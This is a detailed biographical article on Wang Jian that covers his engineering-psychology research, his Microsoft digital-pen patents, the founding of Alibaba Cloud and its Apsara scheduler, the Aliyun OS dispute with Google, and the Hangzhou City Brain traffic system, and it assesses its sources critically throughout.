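# Wang Jian: from Hangzhou University psychologist to founder of Alibaba Cloud

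## Psychology at Hangzhou University and research at Microsoft, to 2008

Wang Jian (王坚, born October 1962) is a Chinese engineer and former psychology professor who founded Alibaba Cloud, the cloud computing business of the e-commerce group Alibaba. Cloud computing means renting computing power and storage in large shared data centres over a network, as needed. According to *Jian Wang*, an author biography from the bookseller Porchlight Books, Alibaba's cloud ranks third in the world among public providers and first in Asia, and Wang took the lead in proposing that companies sell computing as a public service. Neither of his degrees was in computer science. Until he was 45, he worked mostly on how people use machines, first at a university in Hangzhou and then at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. He now directs Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou. He is not the Wang Jian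 (汪建) who co-founded the genomics company BGI.

### Engineering psychology in Hangzhou

Engineering psychology studies how people perceive, decide and act when they use machines, and applies the findings to the design of those machines. A typical question is whether an operator can tell a red lamp from an orange one in strong light, and how bright the lamps have to be. Chinese researchers published a study of this kind in 1986, and a 1988 master's thesis at Hangzhou University compared ways of measuring mental workload, roughly how much of a person's capacity a task uses. When the machine is a computer, the work overlaps with human-computer interaction, the study and design of how people give input to computers and receive output from them.

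Hangzhou was a good place to learn this. The psychologist Chen Li set up China's first industrial psychology programme there, according to Yang's (2011) history of his career. Chen had taken his doctorate at University College London and written the first Chinese book on the subject in 1935. The Japanese invasion of 1937 interrupted his work, and Yang dates his second productive period from 1977. Wang was a student during that revival. Zhejiang University, which later absorbed the programme, counts it among the first in its field in China to confer doctorates (*Applied Psychology*, 2010). The state named the programme a key discipline in 1988, and it acquired the country's first national psychology laboratory. Psychologists elsewhere in China also worked in the field. Li and Lu, in *Lian-Cang Xu*, describe Xu Liancang, who worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as the pioneer of engineering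 psychology.

Wang earned a bachelor's degree in psychology at Hangzhou University in 1984 and a doctorate there in 1990. He joined the faculty, became a professor in 1992, at about thirty, and headed the psychology department from 1994 to 1998. In 1996, while also running Hangzhou's Human Factors Laboratory, he was a visiting professor in the United States at what biographers call "New York State University", presumably the State University of New York.

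Biographers disagree about Wang's doctorate. Alizila's *Wang Jian Has His Head in the Cloud*, a profile from Alibaba's own news site, lists a PhD in engineering from Zhejiang University. Zonebourse's *Jian Wang*, an entry on a French-language investors' site, lists a bachelor's degree and a doctorate from Zhejiang University, both dated to the same year, 1990. The best evidence is the author note in an article Wang published in 1996, while he still worked in Hangzhou, which lists a PhD in engineering psychology from Hangzhou University, 1990. The note was written closest to the time of the degree, and Wang very likely supplied the wording himself.

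The other accounts look like garbled versions of this one. "Engineering" may have lost its second word, unless the university formally classed the degree under engineering, in which case both descriptions are true. The university differs because Hangzhou University merged into Zhejiang University in September 1998, and later writers used the surviving name. According to Alizila, Wang taught at Zhejiang University for several years before Microsoft hired him. Since he joined Microsoft in 1999, nearly all of that teaching must have been at Hangzhou University.

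### The turn to computing

Wang has given two accounts of how he moved towards computers. According to the Alizila profile, he chose psychology because his classmates had talked him into becoming a writer and the subject seemed good preparation, and he discovered computer science and started to program in graduate school. In an interview with 丁, 祝 and 吕 (2026), *下一个十年，杭州技术创新的锚点是科学数据*, published by Zhejiang Daily, he described a week of lectures that Herbert Simon gave in Hangzhou in 1985 as his first contact with AI.

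Simon was an American who also worked in both psychology and computing. 陈's essay on his life, *司马贺之问*, describes him as one of the founders of AI and a researcher in cognitive psychology, computer science and economics. He had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, in 1975 and the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978. For a psychology student in 1985, he was about the best evidence that one person could work in both psychology and computing.

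Simon told his Hangzhou audience that the next decade would be the decade of AI. Wang told 丁 and colleagues that he waited the ten years and nothing happened, but that if AI is a real revolution he is willing to wait another ten. This is a well-polished anecdote, told 41 years after the event, and it is weak evidence of what shaped his career. The dates fit, since the lectures were in 1985, between his two degrees, when he was learning to program. But Wang did not say in either interview that the lectures were the reason he started.

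By the mid-1990s he was designing computer interfaces himself. The 1996 article is about a multimodal interface, one that takes input through several channels at once. The idea was already well established. In 1980 Richard Bolt's team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built a system, "Put that there", in which a user gave a spoken command and pointed to show what "that" and "there" meant.

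Wang's model, VisualMan, combined eye-gaze, voice and hand input for selecting and moving objects in a three-dimensional scene. The eye reaches a target quickly, but people look at many things they don't want to select. Speech works well for commands but poorly for giving exact positions. Hand movements are more precise but slower. An interface that accepts all three therefore needs a rule for combining them, especially when they conflict. Wang's rule used an order of priority among the channels and the context of the interaction.

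Suppose a user is turning a cube by hand and glances at another cube. If gaze always selected an object, the glance would interrupt the turn. If the hand has priority during a turn, the glance has no effect, but the same glance a moment later, with the hand at rest, can select the second cube. Wang designed the model to work with any input device and any application, and tried it in a prototype built around a cube-handling task. This was a modest test for a model he hoped to extend to virtual reality. He was studying how a computer can work out what a person means from imperfect signals, and he took up a similar problem at Microsoft.

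### The digital pen

Wang joined Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, now Microsoft Research Asia, in 1999. His best-documented work there concerns handwritten notes on printed documents. Most computer users still read and annotated documents on paper, Wang, Dang and colleagues observed in *Strokes localization by m-array decoding and fast image matching*, a patent that dates back to a January 2004 application. Getting those notes back into the computer was awkward. According to *Fast error-correcting of embedded interaction codes*, a Microsoft patent by Wang and two other inventors, scanning a marked page creates a new document that often cannot be edited, and there may be no way to separate the handwriting from the print.

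The solution was a pen that writes in ordinary ink and contains a small camera. The camera photographs a pattern on the paper, and software uses the pattern to work out where the pen is, without having to read the handwriting.

The process begins when the computer prints a code along with the text. The code is made of bits, zeros and ones represented by small marks. *Active embedded interaction coding*, an application first filed in October 2002 by Wang Jian, Qiang Wang and colleagues, describes a scheme of this kind. According to *Preprocessing for information pattern analysis* (2009), such a code is useful because the part of the pattern around any location uniquely identifies that location.

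A very short code shows how this is possible. If the seven bits 0010111 are written in a ring and read three at a time, the triples starting from each position in turn are 001, 010, 101, 011, 111, 110 and 100. No triple occurs twice, so a camera image that contains 101 can only have come from the third position. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property an m-sequence. With a window of $n$ bits, it has $2^n - 1$ distinct positions. The m-array in the title of the 2004 patent is the two-dimensional counterpart, in which a small patch of bits replaces the triple. With 36 bits, it is possible to distinguish about 69 billion positions.

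As the user writes, the camera captures small patches of the paper, and the software decodes each image into a position. Joined together, these positions reproduce the pen stroke. A writer may hold the pen at any angle, so the inventors also built information about orientation into the code, which makes decoding easier, according to *Active embedded interaction coding*, Microsoft's US patent for the same invention. Misread bits are harder to deal with, because every patch of the code is meaningful and one wrong bit can yield a valid position elsewhere on the paper. In their error-correction patent, Lin, Wang and Wang (2010) handled this by flipping bits and quickly generating many candidate solutions.

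The computer still has to identify which document the stroke belongs to. Dang, Li and colleagues (2008), in *Global metadata embedding and decoding*, put a document identifier into the pattern by combining an m-array with several copies of itself and encoding the identifier in the copies' starting positions. In Microsoft's *Embedded interaction code document*, the computer creates a file when it prints, recording which stretch of code went onto the pages of which document. When a stroke comes in, the software looks up the code and passes the page and the position on it to the application, which can then show the handwriting in the digital original, separate from the text.

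Wang and his colleagues also worked on a version that needs no special pattern. *Passive embedded interaction coding* (Dang, Ma and colleagues, 2010) describes a method in which the computer turns the image of the page itself into codes, one for each of many locations, and collects them in a codebook. The computer then encodes the camera's picture in the same way and searches the codebook for a match. This method works with plain paper, but the result is less certain because the search may return several possible locations, while a printed code is designed to give one.

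Wang can fairly claim a share of the credit for a particular family of codes and decoding methods; the 2008 patent has seven inventors. Alizila's wording, that he "helped create a special pen", is about right. Some popular profiles credit him with inventing digital ink, the term for pen strokes that a computer stores as data. That is wrong on any ordinary reading, because Microsoft had sold software for pen computers since 1992, seven years before he arrived. The camera pen was not new either. A later patent in the same family, also called *Global metadata embedding and decoding*, mentions the pen made by the company Anoto, which used a camera to photograph paper with a predefined pattern. Chapman, Lahav and Burgess (2009), a paper whose lead author worked at Microsoft, still treated Anoto's system as the standard case and described its rivals as generally more restrictive.

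### The Tablet PC and the move to data

Wang also worked on the Tablet PC, Microsoft's portable computer with a screen that users could write on. Bill Gates showed a prototype in 2000, which Alizila gives as the launch year, but the first machines went on sale in November 2002. They preceded Apple's iPad by years and never found a mass market.

Wang later told Alizila that Microsoft had made two mistakes with the Tablet PC. It had made users operate the device with a stylus, which they found awkward, and it had focused too much on a business tool that would run Microsoft Office. The iPad supports his judgement, since people operated it with their fingers and bought it largely for use at home. But Wang was speaking in hindsight, when he ran Alibaba Cloud and had his own mobile operating system to promote. His criticism of the stylus was also a criticism of his own work, since he had spent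 years on pens. Alizila describes him only as "involved" in the Tablet PC, so it is unclear how far he was responsible for either decision.

According to Alizila, Wang spent nine years at Microsoft as a researcher and programmer, working on user interfaces, machine learning and large-scale data processing. The data processing is the most relevant to his later work, because a cloud business depends on spreading storage and processing across very many computers. It is also the part least is known about. Alizila gives no project, date or result for it, and his pen patents concern a different kind of problem. He probably arrived at Alibaba with some experience of large data systems, but it is hard to say how much.

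Wang rose to be assistant managing director of Microsoft Research Asia. Yicai Global, a Chinese business news service, gives his title there as executive vice president. Both titles translate 常务副院长, literally the executive deputy head of an institute. The second can mislead English readers, because an executive vice president of Microsoft would be one of the most senior people in the corporation, while Wang helped manage one laboratory. He left the post in 2008 and joined Alibaba that September as chief architect.

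## Building Alibaba Cloud and serving as chief technology officer, 2008 to 2016

When Wang arrived as chief architect in September 2008, Alibaba was outgrowing its computers. Its data centres used servers from IBM, databases from Oracle and central storage from EMC, a combination that was standard at the time and nicknamed IOE in the industry. Alibaba Cloud's company magazine, *Tech for Innovation N3* (2023), reports that the business grew ten- to twenty-fold a year in 2008 and 2009, and that a single mid-range system cost $20,000 or more. The magazine is celebratory and was published 14 years after the event, and parts of the story have no better source.

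The way costs rose with growth mattered more than the price of one system. A central database or storage unit has limited capacity, and a customer who nears the limit has to buy a bigger model, usually at a much higher price. Alibaba wanted to add cheap, ordinary machines by the thousand and have software run them as one computer. Capacity would then grow with the number of machines, and the cost of each extra unit of work would stay roughly level. The difficulties were that cheap machines break often and that the software still had to be written.

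### Computing as a utility

In Xconomy's *The New Internet Economy*, an interview from January 2014, Wang made an argument that went beyond saving money. He compared computing to electricity, arguing that Walmart could not exist without electricity as a utility and that internet companies would need computing on the same terms. He had thought of calling the new business General Computing, after General Motors, because he felt "cloud computing" missed the point.

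The American computer scientist John McCarthy had suggested in 1961 that computing might become a public utility, and Amazon had been renting out computing power since 2006, before Alibaba Cloud existed. The claim in Wang's author biography that he took the lead in proposing the idea is therefore too generous, unless it refers only to China. The comparison with electricity is also imperfect, because customers can easily change electricity supplier, but software built for one company's cloud may not run on another's. Wang partly conceded this when he told Xconomy that different "plugs" and "voltages" in computing were a waste of resources.

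Alibaba founded the cloud company in September 2009, with Wang as its first president. *Build World on Cloud Together* (Derek Wang, 2016), a slide deck by one of the company's architects, ties the founding to the group's tenth-anniversary celebrations. Wang Jian had already recruited Lin Chenxi, a former Microsoft colleague, as the first technical head in 2008, and Alibaba Cloud dates the first line of code to 19 February 2009, in an unheated office in Beijing. Lin mostly hired young people instead of experienced infrastructure engineers. One of his first recruits toured more than a dozen universities looking for others, although neither he nor the applicants had ever seen a cloud computing system.

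### How Apsara runs a job

The software is called Apsara in English and Feitian (飞天) in Chinese. Wang's team started with the problem of combining many machines for a task too big for any one of them, whereas many cloud services start by dividing one physical machine into several virtual ones for different customers.

Suppose an analyst wants to know how often shoppers viewed each product yesterday. The logs are far too large for one machine's disks, so Apsara's file system, Pangu, splits them into pieces spread over many machines and stores copies of each piece on different machines. Three copies is the common default in systems of this kind. The analyst's program has one task that counts the views in a single piece of the log and another that adds up the partial counts. Hundreds of instances of the counting task can run at once, each on its own piece.

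*Fuxi*, a 2014 engineering paper by Zhang, Li and colleagues, describes the part of Apsara that assigns work to machines, also called Fuxi. The analyst submits the program with a description of which task feeds which. A central scheduler, FuxiMaster, finds a machine with spare capacity and has it start a manager for that job. The job manager reads the description and requests workers.

A job manager might request ten workers, each with one processor core and 2 gigabytes of memory, with a preference for at least two on machine 1, which holds some of the data. Running the program where the data is stored is usually faster than sending the data across the network. FuxiMaster assigns three workers to machine 1, three to machine 2 and two to machine 3. The request for the remaining two stays in a queue, so the job manager doesn't have to repeat it. When another job releases two cores and 5 gigabytes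 on machine 3, FuxiMaster assigns the last two workers there.

The queue lets the system grow. With hundreds of thousands of tasks running for tens of seconds each, supply and demand change tens of thousands of times a second, too often for any scheduler to redo the whole plan each time. When a machine frees some capacity, FuxiMaster considers only the jobs waiting for that machine, its rack or any machine in the cluster.

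In a cluster of thousands of machines, something is nearly always broken. Each machine sends FuxiMaster a regular signal. If the signal stops, FuxiMaster removes the machine from its list, and the job manager moves the lost work to other machines, where new workers can read another copy of the data. A very slow machine is harder to detect because it still sends its signal. The job manager starts a duplicate of a slow instance on another machine only if most of the other instances have finished, the slow one has taken several times the average time, and it has exceeded a normal running time set by the user. The last condition accounts for instances that take longer because they have more data to process.

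If FuxiMaster itself fails, a standby copy takes over and rebuilds its record of the cluster's state from reports sent by the machines and job managers. Jobs already running continue in the meantime.

### The 5,000-machine cluster

Wang set the team an ambitious target of 5,000 machines in one cluster. Yahoo, a leading user of the open-source alternative Hadoop, had reported that it ran no cluster above 4,000. A rival team at Alibaba working with open-source software had also got close to 4,000 and found each further increase much harder.

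According to Alibaba Cloud's history, the company's support division then warned that the existing clusters would run out of room in June 2013. Instead of continuing to back both projects, Alibaba committed its engineers to the in-house one. That June the team tested it by cutting the power to the whole cluster. A few hours later the vast majority of the servers were running again, with no data lost. The date is slightly uncertain because, according to another Alibaba Cloud article about the company's annual shopping festival, a cluster passed 5,000 machines in August 2013. The test may have taken place in June and regular service may have begun in August.

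Zhang and colleagues are a better source on performance than the company's histories. They ran GraySort, a standard sorting benchmark, on 5,000 servers and sorted 100 terabytes of data in 2,538 seconds, or about 42 minutes. Alibaba Cloud's *Approaching Fuxi, talking about the scheduling and performance optimization of 5000-node cluster* gives a time of 30 minutes and a speed twice Yahoo's, but the paper's figures put the gain over Yahoo at 66.5%. The last column below divides each result by the number of machines.

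| System | Machines | Data sorted | Time (seconds) | Terabytes per minute | Gigabytes per minute per machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 2013 | 5,000 | 100 TB | 2,538 | 2.36 | 0.47 |
| Yahoo, 2012 | 2,100 | 102.5 TB | 4,328 | 1.42 | 0.68 |
| University of California, San Diego, 2011 | 52 | 100 TB | 6,395 | 0.94 | 18 |

Alibaba had the fastest system, but each of its machines did about 30% less work than one of Yahoo's, and the San Diego group got far more work out of each machine than either company. The result shows that Alibaba could make 5,000 machines run one job together, which was the purpose of the project, but not that Apsara used its hardware efficiently.

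The same caution applies to the paper's figures on utilisation. With 1,000 jobs running at once, FuxiMaster took 0.88 milliseconds on average to handle a request, and it assigned 95% of the cluster's memory and 91% of its processor capacity. But the jobs used only about 40% of the memory and under 10% of the processor capacity. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap in memory to users who requested more than they needed, and the gap in processor use to test jobs that did little calculation.

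They tested failures on a smaller cluster of 300 machines. With faults in 15 of them, a job that normally took 1,437 seconds took 1,662, about 16% longer. With faults in 30, it took 1,762 seconds. The paper reports this as a 19.6% slowdown, but the times give nearly 23%. Most of the faulty machines were running slowly rather than completely out of action. Shutting down FuxiMaster as well added only 13 seconds. These are good results, and Alibaba had also been running Fuxi in its own business since 2009.

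### Doubts, money and credit

By the company's account, 2010 to 2012 were the worst years. Wang, until then known as a mild-mannered geek, took to shouting in progress meetings. Employees argued on the internal forum about whether Alibaba should write its own system when open-source software was available. The objection was reasonable, because the rival team was getting results with software that outsiders had already written and tested, and Apsara was unreliable.

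Alibaba Cloud's first customer was a loan service for small firms. In 2009 Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, asked Simon Hu, a senior director in the payments business, to set up the service on condition that it ran on Alibaba Cloud. Data transfers failed, calculations were unstable, and some bugs appeared once and never again. Hu's engineers had to intervene manually to keep the service running. The service improved after a major upgrade. A finance executive would hardly have chosen such an unreliable system without Ma's condition, and a guaranteed customer may have been as valuable to the untested product as funding.

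The funding figure that profiles repeat comes from Wang's own later account on a Chinese television programme. According to an Alibaba Cloud article about the broadcast, Ma overrode internal objections and insisted on investing 1 billion yuan (roughly $150 million at the time) in the cloud every year for ten years. Wang's account is good evidence that he felt he had Ma's support, but weaker evidence of what Alibaba spent. The article also credits Ma with a "profound awareness" that a company cannot last without its own technology, while the 2023 history credits Wang in almost the same words.

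There is little evidence that staff left in large numbers. An article on the developer site BestHub mentions high turnover and several rewrites of the system before its internal launch in 2010, but it also dates Wang's recruitment to 2009, a year late, and repeats the false claim that he invented digital ink. Departures are plausible given the project's long hours and many critics, but no account gives a number.

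Wang can fairly be called the founder of Alibaba Cloud, but not the inventor of Apsara, because the engineers deserve much of the credit for it. The Fuxi paper has six authors, and Wang is not one of them. Five of them, Zhuo Zhang, Chao Li, Yangyu Tao, Renyu Yang and Hong Tang, listed Alibaba Cloud as an affiliation, Yang alongside Beihang University in Beijing. The sixth, Jie Xu, was at Beihang and the University of Leeds. Tang was later the company's chief architect, and Lin had built the first team. Wang came up with the idea of treating a data centre as one computer, set the 5,000-machine target and defended the project inside Alibaba.

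### The phone system and the dispute with Google

While his engineers struggled with the cluster, Wang also led an attempt to enter the smartphone operating system market, against Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nokia. Ma later said that "this crazy guy" had told him Alibaba could have its own mobile system, and Wang happily confirmed to Alizila that Ma meant him. Aliyun OS launched in July 2011. Alizila reported that development took three years and about 1,200 staff, but Wang had not yet joined Alibaba three years before the launch, so the period is probably rounded up.

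On most smartphones, users downloaded, stored and updated apps themselves. Aliyun OS was meant to run apps largely from Alibaba's servers over the internet, so that they would update automatically and the phone would need less memory. This design followed from Wang's view of computing as a utility, with the phone as one more appliance on the network, but it also made the phone depend on a good mobile connection. To widen the choice of software, Aliyun OS could also run some apps written for Google's Android, which caused the trouble.

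The Taiwanese computer maker Acer planned to launch an Aliyun phone, the 2,999-yuan CloudMobile A800, in Shanghai on 13 September 2012, according to The Next Web's *Google forced Android partner Acer to cancel joint smartphone launch, Alibaba claims* (2012). Acer cancelled at the last minute, and Alibaba said Google had threatened to end its cooperation with Acer on Android if the launch went ahead. About 90% of Acer's phones ran Android, according to Alizila's *Acer-Aliyun Phone Launch Delayed After Google Pressure (Updated)*, so Acer could hardly risk losing that cooperation.

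Google based its defence on the Open Handset Alliance, a group of companies it had set up around Android in 2007. Members, including Acer, had promised not to sell phones with incompatible versions of Android. The next day, Google (2012) explained the reason for this rule with a hypothetical example. If an app tells a phone to sleep for a number of milliseconds, but one manufacturer's version of Android reads the number as seconds, the phone sleeps a thousand times too long. The app becomes unusable, and customers and then developers leave. Andy Rubin, the head of Android, applied the rule to Aliyun in a post that appears in MarTech's *Google*. He wrote that Aliyun included Android's runtime, the software that runs Android apps, and was "apparently derived from Android". He later added that Aliyun's app store carried pirated Google apps.

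Alibaba's spokesman John Spelich denied that Aliyun was a version of Android. In the trade article *Google's Rubin*, he described a system with its own runtime and web app engine, built on Linux, the open-source software that Android also uses. Wang instead accused Google of abandoning its motto "Don't be evil" and turning an open project into a "Google OS" in an open letter, translated in The Next Web's *Alibaba CTO* (2012). He wrote that the alliance had become Google's tool for restricting phone makers.

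Wang's argument was stronger than Spelich's, because it holds even if Rubin was right about the code. Google had released Android under a licence that let anyone modify it, and Rubin agreed that Alibaba had no duty to be compatible. Alibaba's strategy chief, Zeng Ming, had already weakened Spelich's case by saying that the company wanted to be "the Android of China". But Acer, Google's partner, had made a promise that Alibaba had not, and if Aliyun was a modified Android, Google was holding Acer to it. Wang still had a point about whether a company as powerful as Google should have asked for such a promise.

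Acer said it still wanted to launch the phone. Later that month, Ma separated the Aliyun phone team from the rest of the business and gave it $200 million, with Wang as chief technology officer of both companies, according to Engadget's *Alibaba spins out Aliyun team with $200 million investment, pep talk* (2012). The system was later renamed YunOS. Tian's *Alibaba Inside*, an undated company presentation, ranks it third among mobile systems, with over 160 million users. Google already had more than 500 million compatible Android devices in September 2012. YunOS never gave Alibaba the independence from Google and Apple that Wang had wanted.

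### Chief technology officer

Wang had become chief technology officer of Alibaba Group in August 2012, a month before the Acer dispute. He also remained president of the cloud company until September 2013, shortly after the cluster reached 5,000 machines. By August 2014, Jiang Peng was president of both the cloud business and YunOS, according to Alibaba Group's *Amendment No.5 to Form F-1* (2014), a filing for its New York stock market listing. The filing lists Wang as one of 27 partners, senior managers who together had the right to nominate most of the company's directors.

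Wang told Xconomy that his main task in the new job was to move Alibaba's business units, of which there were about 25, onto one shared computing infrastructure. He said every software company knew it should do this, but not all were determined to. The job continued his work at the cloud company, except that his customers were now colleagues who might prefer to keep their own systems.

In 2014 he also briefly ran a listed company. The entry *Alibaba Health Information Technology Limited* in Webb-site's database of Hong Kong companies shows that he joined the board on 30 April 2014 and was chairman and chief executive from 9 May 2014 to 17 April 2015. The company was called CITIC 21CN when he took over and changed its name to Alibaba Health in autumn 2014. After he left, Alibaba made Wu Yongming chairman and Wang Lei chief executive.

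Jeff Zhang, a fellow partner who had run the Taobao marketplace, succeeded Wang as chief technology officer in April 2016. Wang stayed at Alibaba as chairman of its technology committee.

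## City Brain, the Chinese Academy of Engineering and the reported return to Alibaba, 2016 to 2023

Jeff Zhang, the new chief technology officer, took charge of carrying out Alibaba's technology plans. Wang remained at Alibaba as chairman of the technology committee, a senior post outside the daily work. CNN (2019) called it the "technology steering committee", which suggests that it advised on direction. The post evidently left Wang time for projects outside the company, and by 2023 it can't have been a full-time job, because journalists reported that year that he was coming back to Alibaba full-time. His main project in these years was City Brain, a system that uses a city's data and cloud computing to run public services, starting with traffic.

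### The origins of City Brain

Hangzhou had about 2.6 million vehicles in 2016, more per thousand residents than any other provincial capital in China, and it was about to host the G20 summit. Wang proposed City Brain to the city before the summit and became the project's chief architect, according to *Future Cities Advisory Outlook 2025* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a report he led for UN-Habitat, the United Nations agency for cities. He worked with volunteers from more than a dozen companies. The report calls the distance between a traffic light and a traffic camera the greatest in the world because, even at the same junction, the camera only recorded the traffic while the light followed a preset timer.

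China Daily's *Tech-savvy Hangzhou tries out new 'City Brain'* (2018) dates the City Brain traffic pilot to April 2016. The South China Morning Post's *Alibaba Cloud to use artificial intelligence to smooth Hangzhou traffic flow* reports that a pilot in the Xiaoshan district began that September.

It is also unclear how far City Brain was Wang's project rather than Alibaba's. Porchlight Books, in its author biography of Wang, calls it a nonprofit initiative and his "personal effort". CNN called it one of Alibaba's inventions, and by early 2019 a handful of other Chinese cities and Kuala Lumpur were using Alibaba's platform. The business that grew around City Brain was not nonprofit, but both descriptions can be true, since Wang and the volunteers may have worked on the Hangzhou design without pay while Alibaba turned the idea into a product.

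### From camera to traffic light

Software on cloud servers identifies and counts the vehicles in images from cameras at junctions. *City brain*, a 2019 technical paper on the platform, particularly emphasizes video as a data source. Satellite positioning data from cars and buses shows how fast traffic is moving between junctions, where there may be no camera. To estimate crowds at stations and large venues, the system also uses data from phone networks, Wi-Fi probes and the navigation service AutoNavi, according to Alibaba Cloud's *City Brain*.

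From all this the software estimates how many vehicles are on each road and how fast they are moving, then adjusts the lights. If two junctions are 500 metres apart and traffic moves at 50 kilometres an hour, a car takes 36 seconds to get from one to the other. If the second light turns green 36 seconds after the first, a line of cars can pass both without stopping, which engineers call a green wave. When traffic slows to 30 kilometres an hour, the trip takes 60 seconds, and on the old setting the second light turns green 24 seconds too early. Unlike a preset timer, a system that measures the speed can correct for this. It also has to account for the side streets, because more green time on the main road means more red for them. Hangzhou's green waves used fixed timings at first and later moved to real-time control.

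The same video can reveal a crash or a broken-down car. The second version of City Brain covered 420 square kilometres and more than 1,300 traffic lights, and sent alerts to the phones of over 200 traffic officers, according to Alizila's *Alibaba Cloud Launched 'ET City Brain 2.0' in Hangzhou*. The system can also give ambulances priority at the lights.

The finding Wang has built on most came from counting vehicles, which showed that only about 300,000 of Hangzhou's roughly 3 million registered vehicles were on the road at peak times. City governments had mostly looked at the number of registered vehicles, which they already had on record, although only the vehicles on the road cause traffic jams.

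### The results and who measured them

Nearly all the published figures come from Alibaba, the Hangzhou authorities or Wang himself. Alibaba Cloud reports that the average speed on Xiaoshan roads with automated signals rose by 15%, saving three minutes of travel time. Those figures are consistent if the trip used to take about 23 minutes. Kazinform's *AI-driven technology reshaping city traffic in China* gives a rise of 15.3% over a year on roads with 128 controlled junctions. It also quotes Sun Shixiang of the Hangzhou public security bureau as saying that travel time had halved. A 15.3% rise in speed shortens a trip by only about 13%, so he presumably meant a particular route.

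A 13% saving would still be a good result for software. But these figures compare traffic before and after City Brain, and Hangzhou was also opening metro lines and restricting car use. China Daily reported that the Xiaoshan traffic police had run more than 60 field tests, with satisfactory results. The police could have isolated City Brain's effect by switching it on and off on alternate days, or by comparing its roads with similar ones that kept the old timers, but none of the published speed figures includes such a comparison.

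The most quoted result is Hangzhou's fall from fifth to 57th among China's most congested cities, which CNN reported in January 2019. Ye Bojie, a driver for the ride-hailing company Didi, told CNN that he had once needed 40 minutes to drive 3 kilometres and that conditions were now "much better". But Hangzhou could also have dropped in the ranking if traffic had got worse in other cities.

Wang and colleagues make the more modest claim that, over the whole period to 2025, Hangzhou's congestion index stayed about the same while its number of vehicles rose by 65%. Even this probably overstates City Brain's effect, by Wang's own reasoning. If the number of registered vehicles is the wrong measure of traffic, its growth is also the wrong measure of how much extra traffic City Brain had to handle.

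The reported time savings are larger for emergency vehicles. China Daily says police, fire and ambulance vehicles saved seven minutes per mission, and Alibaba told CNN that fire engines and ambulances reached the scene in half the time. If both describe the same result, a typical trip fell from 14 minutes to seven. This is easier to believe than a general reduction in congestion, because a system can clear the way for one ambulance without delaying everyone else much. Alibaba Cloud also reports that City Brain identified incidents with an accuracy above 92%, but this figure doesn't measure how many crashes the system missed.

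Wang's favourite example comes from another city. Nanchang, which has more than 5 million people, had restricted driving by licence plate for 11 years. It introduced its own City Brain in 2020 and lifted the restrictions that December. Wang and colleagues compare 2019, with restrictions, and 2022, without them:

| Nanchang | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered vehicles | 1.17 million | 1.48 million |
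| Average speed | 31.9 km/h | 38.0 km/h |
| Congestion index | 1.31 | 1.27 |

The comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because China was still controlling Covid-19 in 2022 by restricting movement, which kept cars off the road. The speed and the congestion index are also hard to reconcile. Such an index usually divides the actual travel time by the time the same trip takes on an empty road. On that definition, the table implies that the empty-road speed rose from about 42 to 48 kilometres an hour. Most of the speed gain would then have come from something other than lighter congestion, such as faster roads or a change in which roads the city measured, although better signals could account for part of it. Nanchang did show that it could end its restrictions without traffic collapsing.

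### Cameras and privacy

Controlling a traffic light requires counting the waiting cars, but not identifying the people in them. The cameras can collect much more than that count. *Hangzhou to unlock door for smart traffic management* (2018), a Hangzhou government page, cites a local official's description of a camera network that would monitor every vehicle on the streets.

As City Brain spread beyond traffic, more of its services came to depend on identity. Registered drivers can leave a car park and pay afterwards, which cuts the exit time from 30 seconds to under two but requires the system to identify whose car has left. The 30-second hotel check-in also requires identifying the guest. More than 50 city departments came to supply data to the central system. In October 2020 Hangzhou's legislature passed an ordinance on City Brain that, according to Wang and colleagues, made previously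 optional data sharing between departments a legal duty. The ordinance's stated aims include protecting citizens' lawful rights. Still, making it easier to reuse data collected for another purpose makes the system more useful to the city while giving residents more reason to worry about it.

CNN raised the privacy concern with Wang as facial recognition was spreading in China, even into public toilets. It cited a survey by the technology company Tencent and the state broadcaster CCTV in which nearly 80% of respondents worried about the effect of AI on their privacy. The survey was about AI in general, so it doesn't measure what Hangzhou's residents thought of City Brain. Wang agreed that "we have to solve the privacy issue", but argued that the benefits would eventually outweigh the concerns because cities would use fewer natural resources.

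This answer is weak, because saving water does not protect a driver whose movements the police can trace. The 2025 report is more specific. It recommends that cities anonymise data, classify it by sensitivity, audit important algorithms and give the public a part in oversight. This is sensible advice for cities in general, but whether it protects anyone in Hangzhou depends on practical rules, such as how long the city keeps its footage and who may search it.

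### A city on a tenth of its resources

In 2016 Wang first asked whether a tenth of a city's present resources could support its future development. The question reflects his larger ambition for City Brain, and he put it at the centre of the UN-Habitat report. The report took nearly a year to write and came out in Bogotá on 1 November 2025, according to the United Nations in China's *Future City Advisory Outlook 2025* (2025). Despite its UN imprint, it is best read as Wang's own case for City Brain. The core writing team came from the volunteers of the Shanghai Haina Academy of Engineering, which Wang initiated, one author ran a research office at Alibaba Cloud, and the Hangzhou city government contributed case studies. The report carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily those of the UN.

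Wang and colleagues begin their argument with waste. A British household uses about 340 litres of water a day and one in northern Ethiopia about 40, and nobody has established how much a household needs. In some places, 30% of the water leaks before it reaches anyone. They conclude that cities should measure what they have and how they use it before building more.

Parking in Hangzhou is their best example. Old records showed about 740,000 spaces, but a proper count found 1.82 million. The city then directed drivers from full car parks to ones with room within 300 metres. Without any construction, the average number of cars using each space per day rose from 1.6 to 1.85, which the report treats as equal to 250,000 new spaces.

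It is also a gain of 16%, far from the 90% saving Wang asks about. The other examples also fall short. The report cites a study in *Nature Communications* that found data-driven traffic lights cut peak travel times by 11% in China's 100 most congested cities. Ireland was losing 46% of its water to leaks in 2018, so even after fixing every leak it would have needed more than half of its supply.

The ratio of moving to registered cars doesn't show that a tenth is possible, though it seems to be why the idea looks plausible. Roads were jammed at peak times even with nine out of ten cars off them. When 丁 and colleagues interviewed him in September 2026, Wang answered his own question by saying that only AI could do it, because AI lets people live better with fewer natural resources, but he gave no calculation. The question is useful for making officials look for waste, but there is little reason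 yet to expect the answer to be yes.

### The argument of *Online*

Wang also explains the reasoning behind City Brain in his book *Online* (在线), published in Chinese in 2016 and later in English as *Being Online*. Its central distinction is between information that is merely digital and information that is online. The UN-Habitat report repeats the three conditions for being online: every bit is on the internet, every bit can flow across it, and software can compute with whatever the bit represents.

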